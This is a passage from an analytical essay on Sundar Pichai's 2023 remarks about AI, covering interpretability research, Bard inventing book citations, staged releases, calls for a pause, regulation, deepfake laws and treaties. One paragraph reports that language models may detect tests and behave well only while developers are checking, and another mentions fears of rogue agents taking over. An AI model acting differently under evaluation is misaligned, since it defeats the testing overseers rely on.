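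Progress since then has come partly from re-examining neurons, the small units that make up a network. Most researchers believed that a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these into cleaner features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations based on neurons can be as compact as those based on the autoencoder's features. They used this finding to build a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons.

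If this result holds for the largest models, researchers will have an easier start because they can read the parts directly. They will still have to work out what the parts do together.

Pichai described our understanding of AI models as partial but improving, and that is still true. Researchers can now identify many of a model's parts and trace how it reaches some short answers, but they can't yet explain every answer a leading model gives. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

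### Invented books

CBS checked whether five books cited by Bard existed and found that Bard had invented them all. It didn't need to look inside the model to do this. Google's remedy at the time was a "Google it" button beside the answer, which left the checking to the user. Pichai told Pelley that he expected progress on the problem, but he didn't promise a solution.

Developers can measure the fault in much the same way, by asking a model questions with known answers and counting the false replies. They need to count admissions of ignorance separately, because "I don't know" doesn't mislead anyone.

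### "Turned it loose on society"

When Pelley asked why Google had released a system it didn't fully understand, Pichai said only that people don't fully understand the human mind either. Presumably he meant that people rely on one another without understanding how brains work, so not fully understanding AI isn't by itself a reason to keep it from the public.

AIwire reported that Bender called this comparison with the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand". "Are humans something that companies 'turn loose' on society?" she asked. Companies don't make and sell people, so our ignorance about the mind doesn't excuse them for releasing a product they don't understand. She also thought the comparison encouraged viewers to see Bard as a sort of person whose faults they had to tolerate, rather than as a product for which Google was responsible.

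She is right about the comparison. People have also had a long time to learn what to expect from each other, and society can hold a person accountable for lying. A chatbot is new, and the same fault can affect millions of users at once.

Pichai could have made a better argument by comparing Bard to a medicine. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully understand how they cause unconsciousness. Doctors rely on them because long experience and careful trials have shown what they do, at what dose and with what risks. By the same reasoning, a company could release a model it can't explain if it had tested the model's behaviour well enough. Developers can measure, for example, how often a model gives false answers.

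But this argument would have committed Google to much more than Pichai's answer did. A drug company tests a drug for a stated use and has to satisfy a regulator before selling it. Google offered Bard for almost any use, as an experiment in limited release, and relied partly on users to find its faults. Bender overlooks Google's testing when she complains about "unscoped, untested systems," but "unscoped" is fair.

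Testing also works less well on AI than on drugs, because a language model may detect from a prompt that it is being tested and answer differently. Nanda cites Anthropic research on this problem in a Claude model. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural tests can miss a model that has learned to act well only while its developers are checking. A company can make do with good tests for faults like invented books, but to rule out a model that behaves well only under test, it would need to examine the model's internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably.

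## Whether society was ready, and the rules Pichai asked for

Pichai told Pelley that institutions adapt too slowly for society to be ready, though he was optimistic because people had started worrying about AI early. He did not say what being ready would involve. AI has too many uses for anyone to test a society's readiness for all of them, but readiness for one harm is easier to define. A country is reasonably ready for fake videos, for example, if a law forbids the harmful ones, somebody enforces it, and victims can get a video removed before it spreads. By that standard, Pichai was right about most of AI's harms in April 2023. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and the US Congress had passed no law restricting chatbots or deepfakes.

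In February 2026, Pichai described AI's pace in even stronger terms, saying that the AI build-out was moving "10 times faster" than earlier industrial revolutions, according to Fortune's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense* (2026). This time he cited the speed as a reason for more spending, in defense of Alphabet's plan to invest at least $175 billion that year.

In the University of Technology Sydney commentary, Michael Davis equated Pichai's mismatch with the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is hard. The dilemma differs somewhat from Pichai's problem, because it would arise even with a technology that developed slowly. But it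 explains why early worry could be valuable, since worried people look for harm while change is still easy.

### Whether early worry leads to preparation

Whether people worried about AI unusually early depends on when AI is considered to have begun. Mass concern came within months of ChatGPT's release but nearly seventy years after AI research began. Davis points out that people have worried about intelligent machines for as long as computers have existed.

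Pew Research Center surveys support Pichai on the speed of the change. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. It was 50 percent in June 2025, according to Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). In May 2026 the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked Pichai about "growing evidence that the public is souring on A.I.", according to the notes to The New York Times' *Our Field Trip to Google I/O*. A worried public puts pressure on governments but may be no better prepared for AI.

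Pichai's comparison is hard to defend for genetic engineering, which he had brought up himself on *Hard Fork* two weeks before the broadcast. Scientists first spliced genes from different organisms in the early 1970s. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to stop certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US government issued safety rules for the research it funded in 1976, and the first drug made this way, human insulin, reached the market in 1982. These scientists raised concerns years before there was a product, whereas the pause letter appeared after a vast number of people were already using ChatGPT.

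Asilomar therefore counts against Pichai's claim that people worried earlier about AI than about other technologies, but it supports his hope that worry leads to preparation. It worked under favourable conditions, though. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of those that could depended on public money, and none had a product at stake.

Nuclear energy is a less encouraging precedent. Physicists in the American bomb project warned of an arms race in June 1945, before anyone had used the bomb, but one followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. Governments controlled civilian nuclear power from the start, yet the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island revealed serious gaps in the training of reactor operators. Early worry helps when somebody has both the power and a reason to act on it, but even then people may overlook an important fault.

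Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gave a different answer from Pichai's when Pelley asked whether change would outstrip people's ability to adapt: "I don't think so." He told CBS News that humans were "an infinitely adaptable species" that had adapted "effortlessly" to smartphones. Davis objected that Hassabis was ignoring the social problems that came with smartphones and social media, which governments had barely begun to address.

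Hassabis was talking about people, while Pichai was talking about institutions. Most people can learn to use a phone in a day, but Australia only began barring children under 16 from holding social media accounts in December 2025, 19 years after Facebook opened to the general public. Hassabis's example is therefore better evidence for Pichai's "no" than for Hassabis's own answer. Hassabis sounded less relaxed by February 2025, when he told Axios that the more AI development became a race, the harder it would be to keep AI safe.

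### Releasing AI in stages

Google responded to the mismatch by releasing AI gradually. Pichai thought Bard was safe because Google had launched it "as an experiment in a limited way". He told Pelley that going slowly would give people time to get used to the technology and debate it, let users report faults, and let Google build better safeguards before releasing stronger models. Pelley adds in his narration that the versions Google was holding back could reason, plan and connect to internet search.

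This is a sensible way to deal with faults that appear often, do limited damage and are easy to correct, such as invented book titles. It is much less useful against a rare disaster, because users may not report a problem until after the damage. It also does little about slow effects, such as a decline in junior hiring, which take years to measure.

Bard's limited release lasted about seven weeks. Google opened the waiting list on 21 March 2023 and abolished it on 10 May, 24 days after the broadcast. That day it also opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories and announced that the chatbot now ran on a newer model, PaLM 2. Seven weeks is long enough to fix some software faults, but too short for any legislature to prepare.

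Google continued to call much more powerful systems "experimental". In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without the usual safety documentation. Google's head of product for Gemini told Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch that the model was an experimental release, meant to gather feedback before the full launch. Pichai had made the same argument in 2023, but Google was now using it to explain why it had published no safety report. The first documentation came about three weeks after the release.

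Companies that delay for long risk falling behind their competitors. In July 2026 Pichai told investors that Google needed Gemini 4 to compete at the next frontier (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*). When the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, came out that autumn, it processed 25 trillion tokens in 72 hours, three times as many as Gemini 3.0 had over the same period, according to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview with Pichai. In the interview Pichai said that having enough computing power to stay at the frontier was non-negotiable for Google, and that its cloud business was giving up short-term revenue for this.

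### Pichai's reply to the pause letter

The pause letter proposed a more drastic way to give institutions time. The *Hard Fork* hosts asked Pichai about it in an episode published on 31 March 2023. When one of them suggested that he could email his engineers and tell them to stop for six months, Pichai asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on. Mollman (2023) reports in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* that Pichai saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". Pichai thought the spirit of the letter was good but did not commit Google to a pause.

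Pichai was right about a pause by Google alone, because Google was behind OpenAI at the time and stopping would have widened OpenAI's lead without slowing the most advanced work. But the signatories wanted every laboratory to stop, by government order if necessary, so they had already proposed the government involvement that Pichai said was missing. He did not offer Google's support for a moratorium binding on every laboratory, though he could have.

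Whether companies need a government to make them pause depends on what each of them wants. Suppose two laboratories would both rather pause together than race, but neither wants to pause alone. If each would most like to race while the other pauses, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, neither can trust the other's promise and somebody has to enforce it. If each would willingly pause as long as the other did, they need only a reliable way to check on each other, such as outside inspectors. Scientists stopped their experiments in 1974 without a law, and Pichai praised their voluntary approach in the same interview. AI companies have far more money at stake, so he had good reason to doubt that promises would be enough, but he did not explain why Asilomar was a model for AI if only governments could make a pause work.

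### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he proposed three steps: AI companies would take in outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones into the arrangement.

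*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier". Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, wrote of the essay, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct". His statement differs greatly from "infinitely adaptable", but it did not commit Google to anything.

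Pichai does not seem to have taken a public position on pacing. In the autumn podcast interview, he said AI was still far from improving itself beyond human control. This suggests he saw less urgency than Amodei, who thought rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and others in Silicon Valley argued that China would catch up if American companies slowed down. This was the main objection to Amodei's plan, and it applied Pichai's 2023 objection to countries. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed. Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to start without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know they were just trying to shape regulation in their own favour. By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions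 emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was reporting a split over a coordinated slowdown.

### Regulation

Regulation of AI in the economy is the first of the three remedies in Pelley's narration, and Europe has gone furthest with it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. In between, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models because the original draft predated ChatGPT and barely covered them.

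The Act's most demanding rules cover high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Companies were due to comply with most of these rules in August 2026. A week before the deadline, an amendment took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the new dates hold, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed, a clear example of the mismatch Pichai described.

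The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed. Some states have acted, including California, which has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026.

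The federal government has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Pichai and other technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. They promised internal risk reviews, outside evaluators and independent scrutiny by company boards. The accord creates no regulator and no standards that a court could enforce, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding" and said, "It's all self-regulating."

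Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential" and compared the new processes to the financial controls of large corporations. The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 makes financial controls compulsory for public companies in the United States. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Congress passed the act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, when the companies' own controls had failed.

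The accord now at least has deadlines. Six companies, including Google, agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

### Fake videos and the laws against them

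The second remedy Pichai asked for was laws to punish abuse. He predicted that AI would make it easy to fabricate a video of Pelley, or of himself, saying something he had never said. That forecast can be tested fairly because both the tools and the laws can be dated.

Skilled people could already make such videos in 2023, so his forecast was about how easy it would become. Google itself was working on the technology, and showed CBS an unreleased program that made video from written descriptions (CBS News, *Google unveils never-before-seen text-to-video AI tool*). The forecast came true in a little over two years. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generated realistic video with matching speech. OpenAI's Sora app followed in September and let users put a consenting person's face and voice into invented scenes.

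China's rules on synthetic media were in force before Pichai spoke. Since January 2023, they have required providers to label realistic content and to tell users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice. The rules may not work well, but their timing shows that a government can legislate ahead of a technology if it wants to.

Western laws came later and have concentrated on sexual images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, signed the day before Google announced Veo 3, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU has banned AI apps that undress people in photographs since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). DeepNude,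 an early app of this kind, had appeared seven years earlier, in 2019.

None of these Western laws would cover Pichai's example unless the fake video of Pelley were sexual. Older laws on fraud and defamation or state laws on election deepfakes might help, but they mostly apply after the video has spread.

### Treaties, and a message about American leadership

Progress on treaties, the third remedy, has been slowest. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires countries that ratify it to protect human rights and democracy when public authorities use AI. It leaves them considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies and does not cover national defence. It also sets no limit on how powerful AI models may be, so it does not resemble the nuclear agreements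 that newspapers compared Pichai's proposal to.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement even though it contained no enforceable commitments. Hassabis told Axios there that rules had to be international, or nations would compete, but that agreeing on them seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He pointed to climate change, on which he saw less cooperation than before. Pichai had also compared AI to climate change on *Hard Fork*, but more hopefully. He expected the collective will to develop over time because both affect everyone, though the record since 2023 supports Hassabis's view more than his.

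Pichai has since shifted his emphasis towards national competition. In April 2026 he said that "America must take the lead" in AI and develop it "boldly and responsibly so every American benefits". Business Today's *Sundar Pichai’s AI warning* (2026) attributed the remarks to an interview with *60 Minutes*, and The American Bazaar also said they came from an interview.

Pichai's remarks were probably a short prepared message. Neither outlet quotes a question, and the longer version in The American Bazaar begins like a speech, with the 250th anniversary of American independence. CBS's *4/19/2026* (2026) lists segments on the Pope, road safety and great white sharks for the episode of 12 April, two days before Business Today's article. The programme also published a film-maker's reflection on the anniversary, CBS News' *Ken Burns on what he thinks would surprise the founders of America*, and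 Pichai's remarks would fit the same series. His message contains nothing about global rules, but a patriotic message for an anniversary is weak evidence that he had given up on them.

### Google's record on regulation

Davis noted that Google was "not completely supportive" of the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, though Pichai was now saying that a company should not decide such questions. Critics of Google go further and say that it calls for regulation but resists specific rules.

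Google's lobbying in Brussels gives them some support. According to documents that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), Google argued that a general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, and that the main duties should fall on whoever puts it to a risky use. There is a reasonable case for this, because the maker of a model can't foresee every use, and a hospital knows more about its patients than Google does. But the hospital can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The final EU AI Act gave duties to both.

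Google took a similar position in the United States. In June 2023, two months after the broadcast, it told the Commerce Department that it preferred to have existing agencies supervise AI rather than a new regulator. In late 2025 Pichai complained that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and asked for a national approach, as Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China* reports. A single national law would be simpler for everyone, but none is in sight, so blocking the state bills would leave companies with fewer rules.

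Pichai said on *Hard Fork* that AI is too important not to regulate, and "too important an area not to regulate well". The second half of that remark is Google's defence, since a company can consistently want regulation and still oppose a bad bill. Google has also accepted some specific rules. In July 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign, though Google warned that the code and the EU's AI Act could slow AI development in Europe. In April 2025 YouTube, which Google owns, backed both the Take It Down Act and a bill that would protect people against unauthorised copies of their voice and likeness. That bill would cover Pichai's example of the fake Pelley.

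The charge is therefore too broad. Google has supported laws against people who misuse AI, even when those laws create work for its own platforms. It has been much less willing to accept binding rules for the companies that build AI models, and the agreement Pichai praised in September 2026 largely leaves those companies to regulate themselves.
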